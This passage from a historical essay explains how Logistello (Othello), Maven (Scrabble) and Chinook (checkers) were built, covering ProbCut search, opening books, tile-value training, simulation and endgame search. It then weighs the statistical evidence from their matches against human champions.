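Rare configurations were another problem, because if a configuration appears in only two training positions, its weight will mostly reflect whatever else happened in those two games. Buro suggests fitting a separate weight for a stage of the game only if the configuration occurs often enough in that stage, say 20 times, and setting the weight to zero if it occurs four times or fewer. For numbers in between, he suggests combining neighbouring stages until there are enough examples.

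Earlier versions of Logistello had a flaw similar to the separate averages in the example. They estimated the value of each configuration independently and then weighted each pattern as a whole. They also needed two measures of mobility. When Buro fitted all the weights together, he could drop the mobility measures, since the line patterns already contained that information. He estimates that the change was worth about as much as searching two ply deeper.

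### ProbCut: using a shallow search to predict a deep one

Alpha-beta search skips a line only when the line cannot affect the choice of move. People are much less careful and ignore most moves after a glance. ProbCut, which Buro developed in 1994, lets a program do something similar with a controlled risk of error.

It relies on the fact that shallow and deep searches of the same position usually give similar scores, as long as the evaluation function is reasonably good. Buro expressed the relationship as

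v_d = a × v_s + b + e

where v_s is the score from the shallow search, v_d is the score from the deep search, and e is a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. To find a, b and σ, he had the program search a large set of positions to both depths and fitted a straight line to the results.

At any point in an alpha-beta search, the program has two limits, α and β. A score of α or less cannot matter, because the player to move already has something at least as good elsewhere. A score of β or more cannot matter either, because the opponent would not allow the position to arise. ProbCut runs the shallow search first and skips the deep one if

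a × v_s + b ≤ α − t × σ or a × v_s + b ≥ β + t × σ

The number t sets how confident the program must be before it drops a move. Suppose a is 1, b is 0, σ is 2 discs and t is 1.5, so the safety margin is 3 discs. The player already has a move worth +3. If the shallow search scores another move at −1, the program drops that move because its score is more than 3 discs below +3. If the shallow search scores it at +1, the deep search might still come out above +3, so the program runs the deep search. If the error is normally distributed, a prediction exactly on the threshold would be wrong about 7% of the time.

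The first version of ProbCut used a four-ply search to predict the result of an eight-ply one. The shallow search adds little work even when it fails to rule anything out, because with ten moves per turn and ideal ordering, alpha-beta search needs about 100 positions for four ply and 10,000 for eight. Buro chose the value of t by trial and error. In *Multi-ProbCut Search* (2002), a set of lecture slides, he describes trying values from 0.5 to 2.5 in tournaments against a version without ProbCut. The best was about 1.5, though 1.0 did almost as well.

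In October 1996 Buro added Multi-ProbCut, which applies the same test at many depths, using a five-ply search to predict the result of one up to 17 ply deep. It uses a lower t in the opening than in the middle of the game. It starts with very shallow checks and then deepens them, so it can reject a hopeless position almost immediately. With it, Logistello could look five to seven ply further ahead along the important lines, and an ordinary search needed 25 times as long to play equally well.

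*Keyano Unplugged* (Brockington, 1997) reports that Buro, Brockington and the programmers behind another program, Hannibal, each independently developed a multi-level version of the original method Buro had published in 1995. Brockington was writing his own Othello program, Keyano, at the University of Alberta.

Near the end of the game, Logistello switched to calculating the result. With 30 minutes per side, it could determine the winner when 22 to 26 squares were still empty. It started earlier with a related method, EndCut, which used shallow searches to estimate the outcome of each line and ignored the unlikely ones. The program then repeated the search with stricter confidence levels while time allowed. Buro says this usually began with 26 or 27 moves to go, and that it found most results at least four ply earlier than a full search would.

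### An opening book without an expert

A program that always plays the same way can lose the same game repeatedly, because an opponent who has won once can just repeat the winning moves. Even a weak player can exploit this by copying the program's moves with the colours reversed, so that the program plays against itself.

Logistello's opening book was a tree of all its stored games, with each line ending in the game's result. At every position, the program evaluated the unplayed moves and added the best one to the tree with its estimated score. It then worked backwards from the ends of the lines, as in an ordinary search.

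Suppose Logistello lost a game after playing a certain opening move. The tree contains that loss, but also the best untried alternative at each of the program's turns. If one of the later alternatives has a score of +1, the program can play the same opening again and switch to that alternative when it reaches that position. If all of them look bad, the opening gets a low score and the program tries another. Logistello could also extend the book without an opponent, by choosing the most promising untried move and playing out a game from there.

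By the time Buro wrote the description on his home page, the opening book contained about 23,000 games and several machines were working on it all day. When he changed the evaluation function in 1997, the program recalculated the whole book. In the second of the *Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello* (1997) games, against a Japanese champion, the program was still following the book at move 29.

Compared with Chinook, this saved the most expert labour. The book still needed some attention. *Tournament Results* records a decisive loss to a program named Eclipse in 1995, after the operator started Logistello with an incomplete book in which several lines had no evaluation.

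### The computer and the remaining human work

Logistello ran on an ordinary PC with a single Pentium Pro processor when it played the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in August 1997. It examined about 160,000 positions a second in the middle of the game and about 480,000 near the end. It needed only 32 megabytes of memory, a small fraction of what Chinook's 1994 machine had.

Accounts of the processor's speed differ. Buro gives 200 MHz in his survey and in his answers to questions about the match, but 233 MHz in his notes on the players. Althoefer (1997) also gives 233 MHz in *Othello man machine match*, a message posted during the match. The difference of about 17% is too small to matter here.

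Faster hardware accounts for only part of Logistello's increase in speed. In 1993 the program examined 16,000 positions a second on a Sun workstation. By Buro's rough estimates, a 200 MHz Pentium Pro was about three and a half times as fast as that machine, but Logistello ran ten times as fast on it. The remaining factor of almost three presumably came from better code. Rivals with more computing power also did not necessarily do better. At the Paderborn tournament in 1995, Keyano ran on eight processors with about nine times the power of Logistello's machine but came third, while Logistello won all 13 of its games.

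Buro had more computers for development than he used in the match. For one set of experiments in the 1995 paper, he ran tournaments between versions of the program on seven workstations at once. He does not say how much the equipment cost or who paid for the machines used for the opening book.

Buro still had to do some of the work himself. He chose the patterns after many experiments with their accuracy and speed, although he wrote in his answers about the match that Logistello "taught itself to play Othello". He had worked out a procedure for generating useful configurations automatically, but the version that played Murakami used his own selection. In November 1996, after the program had played in tournaments for three years, he also fixed a major error in how it estimated its tables.

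Most of Buro's effort seems to have gone into programming and experiments. When he released the source code, he apologised for its state. It included "a zillion tools" for converting game files, computing statistics, solving regression problems and running tournaments, and some of the comments were still in German. He could hardly tell any more which files the program used.

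## How Brian Sheppard built Maven

Maven, like Logistello, was mostly one person's work. Sheppard had a mathematics degree from Harvard College and wrote the first version in 1986, three years before the Alberta group started on Chinook. By 1993 he was selling the program to Scrabble players. Hasbro acquired the rights in 1996, and Sheppard defended his doctoral thesis in 2002.

Sheppard writes in his essay that he knew no expert players when he began and had none of their writings, so he had to work out for himself what makes a good move. He thinks this may have been lucky. In his view, almost every rule that experts followed before Maven has turned out to be false.

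### Typing in the dictionary

Sheppard could not get the official words in electronic form, so he bought a copy of the *Official Scrabble Players Dictionary* and typed it in. He halved the typing by inventing a shorthand that a program expanded into full words. For example, the program turned "v assert -or -ors" into ASSERT, ASSERTED, ASSERTING, ASSERTS, ASSERTOR and ASSERTORS.

The first draft of Sheppard's word list left out 2% of the words and misspelled another 1%. He proofread it, then checked the words that matter most in play, such as the two-letter words and those with a J, Q, X or Z, against printed lists. Several years later he compared his list with one that someone else had typed and found eight remaining errors in 95,000 words. The dictionary's main entries stop at eight letters, so he also scanned a general dictionary for longer words and proofread those.

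Sheppard estimates that the data entry took "several man-months". This is the only labour figure in his essay, and it doesn't include any of the programming.

### Finding every legal play

A Scrabble program needs to find legal plays quickly, but early programs were slow. Appel and Jacobson (1988) list several. Peter Weinberger's program at Bell Laboratories checked a dictionary of about 64,000 words, discarding those that could not fit, and took a minute or two per move. Stuart Shapiro's group in Buffalo used at most 2,000 words and still needed 30 to 40 seconds.

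Appel and Jacobson wrote a much faster program in 1983. It started from the board instead of the dictionary:

1. Mark every empty square next to a tile. After the first turn, any new word has to cover at least one of these squares.
2. For each empty square, work out which letters could go there without spoiling a word in the other direction. If A and T stand directly below a square, it can take a B, C or E, which make BAT, CAT and EAT, but not a J.
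3. Starting at a marked square, build words one letter at a time from the rack and the tiles already on the board. Give up on a line as soon as no word in the dictionary contains those letters in that place.

Step 2 lets the program search for horizontal plays one row at a time without checking the rest of the board. It finds vertical plays the same way, with the board turned on its side.

Step 3 needs a dictionary that shows which letters can come next. Appel and Jacobson stored theirs as a branching graph in which words that begin alike share a path, so CAR, CARS and CAT all start with the same two steps. They then merged identical endings. EAR, EARS and EAT continue after the first letter as CAR, CARS and CAT do, so both groups can use one copy of those endings.

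Merging reduced the graph from 117,150 points to 19,853. The dictionary of about 94,000 words took up 780 kilobytes as a plain list but only 175 as a merged graph, which even a modest computer of the time could hold in memory. On a VAX minicomputer, the program averaged 1.4 seconds per turn. It found about 450 legal plays each turn, fewer than the 700 or more in later counts.

Sheppard tried several methods for Maven and settled on this kind of graph. His first version came two years before Appel and Jacobson published, so he probably did not take his original method from their article. A later type of graph was about twice as fast but took up five times the space. Sheppard kept the smaller one because people playing against Maven could not tell the difference.

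### Putting a value on the tiles kept

The highest-scoring play is often not the best one, because it may leave a player with tiles that are hard to use. Sheppard reasoned that a play changes the score, the tiles left on the rack and the position on the board, so he wrote its value as

value = points scored + value of the tiles kept + value of the position

The move generator already supplied each play's score. Sheppard decided that he could nearly ignore the board position, because both players share the board and an opening for one is usually an opening for the other. The opponent gets the first chance to use it, but Maven would probably be the stronger player and so gain more from open boards. He made one exception, for plays that give the opponent direct access to a triple-word square, and calculated that even such a play usually loses less than three points.

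The first version of Maven had about 100 values for tiles: one for each letter and the blank, one for each tile that can occur twice, more for triples and quadruples, and one for holding Q and U together. It valued a rack by adding up all the values that applied. The values for duplicates matter because some pairs are far worse than others. As *Variance Decomposition and Replication In Scrabble* notes, two Us are worth much less than two Es, which fit into many more words.

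Sheppard had Maven play against itself, starting with no knowledge of what any tile was worth, and adjusted each tile's value to predict the points that players went on to score. If players who keep an S later score about eight points more than they otherwise would, the value of an S moves towards +8.

The tiles' face values are a poor guide to Maven's values for keeping them. Pete Finley, a former chairman of the Association of British Scrabble Players, lists Maven's values for the international word list in his guide, *Analysing games using Maven*. According to Finley, a blank is worth 25 points to keep, although it scores nothing when played, and an S is worth 8. A Q, which scores ten, is worth −9 because it is so hard to get rid of.

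Training took one day, far less than Logistello's, but Sheppard had only about a hundred weights to fit, while Buro had over a million. Sheppard writes that after this training, Maven's evaluation was already beyond the level of the human champions of the time. This is his own judgement, but he had Maven's games against people as evidence.

Experts had told Sheppard that a good player must adjust to the score, to the opponent's strength, and to whether the board needs opening up or closing down. Maven did none of this, and Sheppard concluded from those games that such adjustments mattered little compared with scoring points and keeping good tiles.

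He later added terms for the balance of vowels and consonants and for the tiles still in the bag, and the number of values grew to more than 400. Quackle, a program that many tournament players use, still follows the basic formula. It ranks plays by their score and the tiles they leave, according to *Statistical mechanics for Scrabble predicts strategy, entropy and language* (2026).

### Playing a position out many times

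The next improvement came from Ron Tiekert, a Scrabble champion who studied difficult positions by playing them out by hand dozens of times, drawing new tiles each time and writing down the results. He suggested that Maven could do the same overnight, and much faster.

Sheppard called the method simulation. Maven first uses points and tile values to pick a set of promising plays. For each one, it deals the opponent a random rack from the unseen tiles, plays the opponent's reply, draws new tiles for itself and plays again. Each trial lasts two to four ply, according to *Scrabble*, a University of Alberta page on such programs. After many trials, Maven chooses the play with the best average.

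Suppose Maven holds A, E, G, R, S, U and V. It can play GEARS and keep U and V, or use an E on the board to play VAGUE and keep E, R and S. The tile values below are the ones Finley lists, but the scores are invented:

| Play | Points | Tiles kept | Value of tiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEARS | 38 | U, V | −4 − 6 = −10 | 28 |
| VAGUE | 26 | E, R, S | 2 + 1 + 8 = +11 | 37 |

GEARS scores 12 points more, but VAGUE comes out nine points ahead once the tiles count. Maven now simulates both plays. In these four trials, which are also invented, the lead is what Maven scores with the first play, minus the opponent's reply, plus Maven's next play:

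| Trial | GEARS: reply, next play | Lead | VAGUE: reply, next play | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24, 19 | +33 | 30, 74 | +70 |
| 2 | 31, 16 | +23 | 82, 28 | −28 |
| 3 | 22, 24 | +40 | 48, 32 | +10 |
| 4 | 35, 21 | +24 | 40, 70 | +56 |
| Average | 28, 20 | +30 | 50, 51 | +27 |

After VAGUE, Maven's next play averages 51 points instead of 20, because the good tiles it kept allow two plays that use all seven tiles. But the opponent's replies average 50 points instead of 28, because VAGUE here opens a line to a triple-word square. The formula left out the position, while simulation accounts for it without needing a rule about triple-word squares.

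Four trials are far too few to separate plays that are three points apart. If the lead has a standard deviation of 40 points across trials, the average of *n* trials has a standard error of 40/√*n*, which is 20 points for four trials, 4 points for 100 and about 1.3 points for 1,000. Finley used 1,000 trials for tournament games and 300 for a quick look. He warned against dropping plays too early because their order could still change a lot after the first 100 trials.

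At first, simulation was too slow for anything but analysis. By the mid-1990s, computers were fast enough for Maven to simulate during a game under tournament time limits, with some help from better methods. Sheppard had the program test every play against the same set of racks, so a lucky draw for the opponent counted equally against each play. He also had it spend most of its trials on the plays that were doing best.

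Looking further ahead did not help much. Players replace most of their tiles within a couple of turns, so a longer trial takes more time and adds mostly luck. The exception is late in the game. Finley advised users to have Maven play each trial to the end once twelve or fewer tiles remained unseen.

### The endgame

Maven's games against people exposed one serious weakness in how it played once the bag was empty. It would fail to block a good spot for the opponent, or leave itself with tiles it could not play. The player who finishes first gains points for the tiles the opponent still holds, so these mistakes could lose Maven a lot of points.

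Alpha-beta search should work once the bag is empty, since nothing is hidden, but Sheppard found several practical obstacles. Maven needed about a second to generate the plays in one position, which allowed it about 120 positions per search. With about 200 legal plays, it could not have looked at even one reply to each. Alpha-beta search also needs to examine good plays first, but Maven's generator produced plays in the order of the rows on the board.

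Endgames are hardest when one player is stuck with a tile. *Exhaustively solving Scrabble endgames using chess programming techniques* (2023) analyses one from the 2019 US championship. The player to move was 51 points behind and held D, G, I, L, O, P and R, while the opponent had a Q they could not play. The best plan was to play a tile or two at a time, scoring on each turn while the opponent ran out of moves. The best line began with a single P for 14 points and lasted nine turns, with the opponent passing on one of them. Even with 20 points for the Q, the player would have lost by three.

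The highest-scoring plays are almost always bad in such endgames, so an evaluation function that looks one move ahead is useless.

Sheppard says he had read nearly every paper about search algorithms ever written. He chose B*, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner had published in 1979. B* gives each play a lower and an upper bound on its value and searches only until one play is certain to be the best.

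Suppose that Maven has three possible plays, with these invented bounds on the final difference in points:

| Play | At first | After searching replies |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10 to +30 | +15 to +25 |
| B | +5 to +22 | +6 to +14 |
| C | −8 to +4 | not searched |

Maven can drop C at once, because C is worth at most +4 and A is worth at least +10. The ranges for A and B overlap, so the program examines the opponent's replies to B. One reply would leave Maven with between +6 and +14, and another with between +8 and +20. The opponent can choose either, so B is worth at least the smaller of the two lower bounds, +6, and at most the smaller of the two upper bounds, +14. On Maven's own turns, the program uses the larger lower bound and the larger upper bound.

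It then does the same for A, whose range narrows to between +15 and +25. Even the worst result for A now beats the best result for B, so the search stops without finding A's exact value. This saves a great deal of work when the program can examine only 120 positions.

The method depends on correct bounds, but Sheppard's were estimates that were right in the great majority of positions. If Maven found an answer with time to spare, it widened every estimate by one point and searched again, which gradually uncovered the errors. *Exhaustively solving Scrabble endgames using chess programming techniques* cites Sheppard's thesis as saying that B* fails in some endgames. Its author had first planned to copy Sheppard's method, but the paper calls his journal article sparse on how it works. Maven's endgame was very strong but not perfect, and Finley considered it the program's best feature.

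Maven can also make an exact calculation when one tile is left in the bag, as happens in almost half of all games. Any of the eight unseen tiles might be the one in the bag, so the program plays out the endgame for each possibility and counts how many it would win. Its usual formula, which ranks plays by points and tile values, can be badly wrong at this stage. In more than 1% of these positions, it ranks over 50 other plays above the best one.

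### Customers, Hasbro and the doctorate

In 1993 Sheppard was selling Maven for the Macintosh by mail from Concord, Massachusetts, for $75. The video game database MobyGames lists a Windows version from 1995. Its page *Brian Sheppard* credits him for the artificial intelligence in the official 1996 Scrabble game and as Maven's creator in the official 1999 and 2002 games.

Finley writes that Hasbro bought the rights to Maven. John O'Laughlin, a tournament player who later co-wrote Quackle, calls the deal a licence in his interview for CoCo's *Scrabbler Q&A*. Neither gives the price. Maven was ten years old by then, so Hasbro's money cannot have paid for the early work, although Sheppard's job at Hasbro Interactive may have paid for some later improvements.

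Sheppard does not mention a grant or sponsor in his essay, or say whether he wrote Maven in his spare time. The program ran on an ordinary Macintosh, so he did not need machines like those Silicon Graphics lent to the Chinook team.

Hasbro's official CD-ROM game did not include the full Maven program. O'Laughlin was puzzled to hear tournament players praise Maven as a powerful tool, because the CD-ROM version seemed to choose plays only by their score and the tiles they left on the rack. He later learned that players were emailing each other illicit copies of the original, which could run simulations.

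Selling to serious players also gave Sheppard plenty of contact with experts. He compared Maven's choices with theirs and published games with comments "written" by the program to see how experts would respond. He also produced a series of booklets analysing difficult positions. Some of these discussions pointed to real problems, while others only reassured him.

Academic recognition came last, with Sheppard's *World-championship-caliber Scrabble* (2002), published in *Artificial Intelligence* in January of that year. According to its abstract, Maven was the first program to show against human opponents that it could outplay the best of them. Sheppard defended his thesis on 5 July. Universiteit Maastricht's notice of the defence (2002) describes the combined methods as already stronger than any human player and predicts that refining them would lead to practically perfect play. By the time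 he published a revised version of the endgame chapter, Sheppard was working at his own company in Concord.

### What came cheaply and what did not

Much of Maven's strength came from tasks that are hard for people but easy for a computer. A serious player spends years learning words. O'Laughlin had memorised the 1,000 most useful seven-letter words and as many eight-letter ones from flashcards before visiting a Scrabble club. Sheppard had to type in the dictionary only once, and from then on Maven had every word available, found every legal play and scored it correctly.

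Two earlier programs suggest how much a large vocabulary helped. MONTY, a commercial program, used some strategy but knew only 44,000 words, and the experts who reviewed it beat it consistently. Appel and Jacobson's program had no strategy but knew about twice as many words, and people rarely beat it. The comparison is rough because the two programs faced different opponents.

Appel and Jacobson print the full record of one game, which Jacobson played against their program on a Macintosh. Jacobson took several minutes over each move, and the computer took several seconds. Jacobson led 98–76 after two turns but lost 457–379. The program finished with two tiles it could not play, because it never planned ahead. Appel and Jacobson had written it in about 1,500 lines of code, compared with some 50,000 for Chinook.

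Their article also proposes improving the program by valuing the tiles a player keeps, testing plays against random racks for the opponent, and searching the endgame. Sheppard did all three, and most of what he invented for Maven went into them. For the endgame he had to abandon his original approach completely.

The opponent's hidden tiles remained a problem. Maven's simulations dealt the opponent a random rack, as if that player's earlier moves revealed nothing. In fact they reveal a good deal, because someone who has just passed up a high score is probably holding good tiles. Richards and Amir, in *Opponent Modeling in Scrabble* (2007), used Bayes' theorem to take account of this:

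P(tiles kept | play) ∝ P(play | tiles kept) × P(tiles kept)

For each set of tiles the opponent might have kept, the program estimates how likely the observed play would have been and multiplies that by the prior chance of the opponent holding those tiles. Richards and Amir kept their model crude so that it would run quickly. Their program still played significantly better than an existing Scrabble program, at a time when computers were already better than the best human players.

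## What the matches against champions show

Chinook, Logistello and Maven played only a few formal matches against the best human players, most of them short. Logistello won all its games. Maven won about 60% of its games at Scrabble, which involves a lot of luck, and Chinook drew nearly all of its games.

### Logistello: eight wins in eight games

On 31 July 1997 Logistello played two games over the internet against Tetsuya Nakajima, who had just won the Meijin, a prestigious Japanese tournament. Each side had 30 minutes per game. Logistello won 39–25 and 35–29. According to *Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello*, the program's forecast for the second game changed several times before it settled on a narrow win.

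The match with the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, ran from 4 to 7 August at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton. *Match Rules* gave each player two hours per game and had them swap colours after each game. The prize was $4,000. The players would complete all six games even if one won the first four, because, as *Frequently asked questions about the match* points out, 4–2 is a very different result from 6–0.

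Logistello won all six games. The first three ended 48–16, 48–16 and 38–26, according to scores Althoefer posted during the match. Murakami (2000), in *Othello*, gives 55–9 for the fourth and 37–27 for the sixth. The total was 264 discs to 120, so the fifth must have ended 38–26.

If two players are equal and never draw, the chance that a particular one of them wins six games in a row is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. A player with a 61% chance of winning each game would win all six about 5% of the time (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05), and a weaker player would do so less often. Logistello's six wins are good evidence that it was better than Murakami, but we can't tell from them alone whether it would have won 65% of a longer match or 99%.

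The margins are more informative. Logistello won by an average of 24 discs over six games, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 40 for the true average. The interval is rough because there were so few games, and a losing player may take risks that widen the margin. Still, the interval is well above zero, the average expected between equal players.

Murakami had a fair chance to prepare. Hundreds of Logistello's games were public, Buro had published the program's methods, and Murakami studied transcripts before the match. He had hoped to win at least one game, but afterwards he thought he would have lost even if he had been ten times stronger. He told *The Washington Post* that he felt "like Carl Lewis competing with a motorcycle", though the paper printed "a car" instead of "Carl Lewis". He won the world title again in 1998, so he was not in decline.

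Much of the gap came from the endgame, which Logistello could calculate exactly. In the fifth game, it found a certain win of at least 34–30 soon after Murakami's 35th move, when he knew only that he seemed a little behind. Strong players make mistakes much later than that. At the 1996 world championship, David Shaman, a former champion, thought for several minutes with five squares left but missed the best move and drew a game he could have won 33–31. Murakami writes that most experienced players, including himself, would have made the same mistake.

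### Maven: a winning record in a game with luck

Maven's results against strong players are less one-sided:

| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1986 | Tournament with an elite field | 8 | 2 |
| 1997 | Adam Logan | 0 | 2 |
| March 1998 | Joel Sherman and Matt Graham, playing as a team | 6 | 3 |
| July 1998 | Adam Logan | 9 | 5 |

Sherman was the world champion and Graham the runner-up. It isn't clear whether consulting each other helped or hindered them in their match, an exhibition sponsored by *The New York Times*. Logan played both of his matches at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He was one of the best players in North America but not the reigning world champion. Older reports in *Graduate Student Wins Scrabble Championship* that he won 24 of his 27 games at the 1996 North American championship. According to the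 National Scrabble Association's *Adam Logan* (1999), he came ninth at the 1997 world championship.

Neither 1998 result alone is strong evidence that Maven was better than its opponents. If they had been equal, Maven would have scored 6–3 or better about 25% of the time, and 9–5 or better about 21% of the time. The two matches combined were 15–8, a score Maven would have equaled or beaten about 10% of the time. Adding the two losses from 1997 makes the record 15–10 and raises that figure to 21%.

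That record is a win rate of 60%. The usual 95% interval for a win rate of 60% over *n* games is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*)

The lower end of the interval rises above 0.50 only when *n* is more than 92, so a program that wins 60% of its games must play roughly 90 to 100 before the results alone can rule out an even contest. Maven had played 25 games in these matches.

The twelfth game of Maven's 1998 match against Logan shows how much can depend on a few tiles. Logan led 438–340 near the end, and the board seemed to have no room for a play using all seven tiles. Maven then played MOUTHPART for 92 points and gained 8 more for the tiles Logan still held, winning 440–438. Without that play, the match would have ended 8–6.

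Comparing each play with the best one available from the same rack removes much of this luck. Such an analysis of the 14 games against Logan found that he lost an average of 40 points a game through mistakes, while Maven lost nine. More than half of Maven's lost points came from seven missed chances to exchange tiles. Most of the rest came from programming errors, which Sheppard later corrected.

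A gap of 31 points a game is large but does not guarantee many more wins. If luck gives the final margin a standard deviation of 100 points, a figure assumed here for illustration, a player who is 31 points better on average would win about 62% of games, close to the 64% that Maven won against Logan. Even a program that played perfectly would lose often. The main weakness of this evidence is that someone had to decide which play was best, presumably using simulations like Maven's, so the analysis may have favoured Maven's style of play.

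I think the move analysis and the match results together make it likely that Maven was the stronger player by 1998, though the scores don't prove it. *World-championship-caliber Scrabble* treats Maven's superiority as settled. After the second Logan match, Sheppard challenged anyone who doubted it to come and play. Nobody did, but strong players may have stayed away for reasons other than Maven's strength.

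### Chinook: almost all draws

Top checkers players so rarely lose that a match between them can end with hardly a decisive game. Chinook's main results were:

| Date | Opponent and event | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | Marion Tinsley, US championship | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| December 1990 | Tinsley, exhibition in Edmonton | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| August 1992 | Tinsley, title match in London | 2 | 4 | 33 |
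| April 1994 | Derek Oldbury, private test match | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| July 1994 | Don Lafferty, match in Edmonton | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| August 1994 | Tinsley, US championship | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| August 1994 | Tinsley, title match in Boston | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| August 1994 | Lafferty, title match in Boston | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| January 1995 | Lafferty, title match in Mississippi | 1 | 0 | 31 |

Chinook earned a title match by finishing second in 1990, but the American and English checkers federations did not want a computer playing for a human title. Tinsley resigned his championship and agreed to play anyway. The federations then created a separate "man-machine" world title.

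The London match was the best of 40 games, with $10,000 in prize money split 60–40. Schaeffer publicly predicted that Tinsley would win 4–0 or 5–1, but privately feared a heavier loss. Tinsley won the fifth game and missed a win in the seventh. Chinook won the eighth. The Independent's *Draughts champion feels chill of defeat* reported this as the first time a machine had beaten an acknowledged world champion in official competition. Tinsley later fell behind but recovered to lead 4–2 with one game left, so Chinook could no longer catch him.

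This score is weaker evidence of Tinsley's superiority than it looks. If the players had been equal, he would have won at least four of the six decisive games about 34% of the time. One of his wins was the forfeit after Chinook froze in a drawn position. On the other hand, he missed a win, and Chinook was lucky to draw the first game despite the errors in its endgame databases.

By 1994 Chinook was clearly stronger. Oldbury had taken over the human title when Tinsley gave it up, and Chinook beat him 3–0 with nine draws. The team kept the score and the games secret so that Tinsley could not study them. In all three wins, Chinook had already announced a draw, but it kept choosing the hardest drawing lines until Oldbury made a mistake. At the US championship that August, Chinook, Tinsley and Lafferty tied for first place. Tinsley had not shared first place there for over 40 years.

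### Was Chinook better than Tinsley in 1994?

The rematch in Boston ended before it could settle the question. Silicon Graphics (1994) announced a match of 30 games and described Chinook as the world's number two player. After six draws Tinsley slept badly, went to hospital for tests, and resigned the match and the title on 18 August. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following Tuesday, and he died in April 1995.

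Chinook therefore became champion without beating Tinsley in a match. Over the 67 games listed above, Tinsley won five, lost two and drew 60. Schaeffer and Lake admit that this was an unsatisfactory way to win the title, and the team accepted that nobody could say whether the 1994 program was better than Tinsley. Schaeffer (2019), in *World Checkers Champion*, still called the victory "bittersweet" 25 years later.

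The six draws do little to settle the matter. In 1992, 33 of the 39 games were draws. At that rate, six draws in a row would happen 37% of the time, so the Boston result would not be surprising even if neither player had changed since London. With the four draws from the US championship added, the run would still happen 19% of the time. Tinsley may also have been playing below his best because of his illness. He made an early mistake in the second Boston game but found the only way to save it.

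The reply relies on how rarely Chinook lost to anyone. Schaeffer and Lake count one loss in its last 242 games against the world's strongest players, more than 220 of them against grandmasters. They add that it drew one game from a lost position. One loss in 242 is a rate of 0.4%, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 2%. In 1992 Chinook had lost seven of 99 tournament and match games, or three of 60 (5%) excluding those against Tinsley.

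The program's one later loss was to Lafferty, who had flown to Boston to challenge for the title after Tinsley withdrew. It lost because someone repairing the program after the US championship had written "and" where the rule needed "or". A bug is still a real weakness in a match, but this one was easy to fix.

This record shows that Chinook had become extremely hard to beat, but not that it could beat Tinsley, who played in very few of those games. A program that never loses can still draw every game against a player who never loses either. Lafferty nearly drew every game in the three matches of 1994 and 1995, in which Chinook won two games, lost one and drew 67. If the two were equal, Chinook would win at least two of three decisive games half the time.

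Ratings use results against the whole field. Early in 1996 the American Checker Federation rated Chinook at 2712, ahead of Ron King at 2632, Asa Long at 2631 and Lafferty at 2625. A player with an 80-point lead should score about 60%, counting a draw as half a win. Chinook scored 72% against King, with seven wins, no losses and nine draws, which fits this well. If the two had been equal, the chance of Chinook winning all seven decisive games would have been 1 in 128.

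The ratings were less accurate for Lafferty. They implied that Chinook should score about 62% against him, but it scored 51%. King played aggressively and lost several games in a typical tournament, while Lafferty took few risks. A rating partly measures how often a player beats opponents who take chances, so it is a poor guide to results against someone as careful as Lafferty or Tinsley.

Chinook's cautious play also kept its winning margin down. The University of Alberta's *Man vs. Machine World Championship* gives the final score of the 1995 match with Lafferty as 16.5–15.5. The team could have changed the program to win more often, but they cared more about not losing. Peterson (1997), in *Silicon Champions of the Game*, reports that Schaeffer's team later removed the restrictions added to counter Tinsley. Chinook then won more often and still did not lose. Peterson nevertheless called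 whether it could have beaten Tinsley a "nagging" question.

The only decisive game in Mississippi is better evidence of Chinook's superiority than the match score. Lafferty deliberately steered towards an ending he thought he could draw, but Chinook's search and databases had already identified it as a win for the program many moves earlier. Two years later, Lafferty asked Schaeffer about a position that checkers players had considered a win for white since 1900. According to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, Chinook found a draw in a split second, and Lafferty then spotted an error on the third move of the accepted analysis.

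On this evidence, Chinook was probably at least close to Tinsley's level in August 1994, but the games don't show that it was superhuman then.

### When each program crossed the human range

Logistello probably surpassed the best human Othello players between 1994 and August 1997. Programmers had claimed success too early before. BILL was a leading program of the late 1980s, and its developers thought it might be the best Othello player in the world. When Buro tested BILL before the Murakami match, it was only about as strong as Logistello looking three ply ahead, which he considered mediocre by the human standards of 1997.

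The start of the range is less certain than the end. *Tournament Results* shows a human player, Colin Springer, level with Logistello on four points out of five in an online tournament in 1994. One short event does not prove that they were equally strong, but it gives some reason to doubt that Logistello had already passed the champions when it first won a tournament in 1993. Logistello beat Murakami by so much in August 1997 that it had probably passed the champions some time earlier.

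Chinook most likely overtook the best human players between 1994 and 1996. It had lost to Tinsley and three other players in the summer of 1992, so an earlier date is hard to defend. By early 1996 it had the highest rating, a long run with only one loss and a convincing record against King. When the team retired it from human competition in 1997, its lead over the highest-rated person had grown to 200 rating points, which corresponds to scoring about 75% against that player.

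Tinsley's death in April 1995 complicates the date because the best living player sets the top of the human range, so the standard dropped without any change to the program. If the standard is instead Tinsley at his best, no match can provide a date. The 2007 proof that checkers is a draw guarantees that the finished program would not have lost to him, but he might have drawn every game.

Maven has the widest range of possible dates for overtaking the top human players, from 1986 to 1998. Sheppard believed that a single day of training had made its evaluation better than that of the champions of the time. Its result in the 1986 tournament offers some support, since it won eight of its ten games, but it finished second on a tie-break, so at least one person did equally well. It also still had serious endgame problems. The move analysis from July 1998 is the first strong evidence that it played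 better than a top human.

It is uncertain when Maven passed the human champions, and the date makes a large difference to how much work that took. If Sheppard was right about the early version, a word list, a move generator and about a hundred tile values were enough, and the simulations came later. If Maven passed the champions in the mid-1990s, the work also included the endgame search, the simulations and up to ten years of improvements.

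## Experiments on what made the programs stronger

A programmer can find out how much one part of a program adds to its strength by changing only that part and playing the new version against the old one. Buro ran many such tests on Logistello, and the Chinook team ran a few. Sheppard reports none in his essay on Maven.

These matches need no human opponent, but many were still too short. If two versions are equally strong and never draw, the 95% margin of error on the score is about 12 percentage points after 70 games, 8 after 140, 5 after 434 and 3 after 1,000. Draws reduce the margin somewhat.

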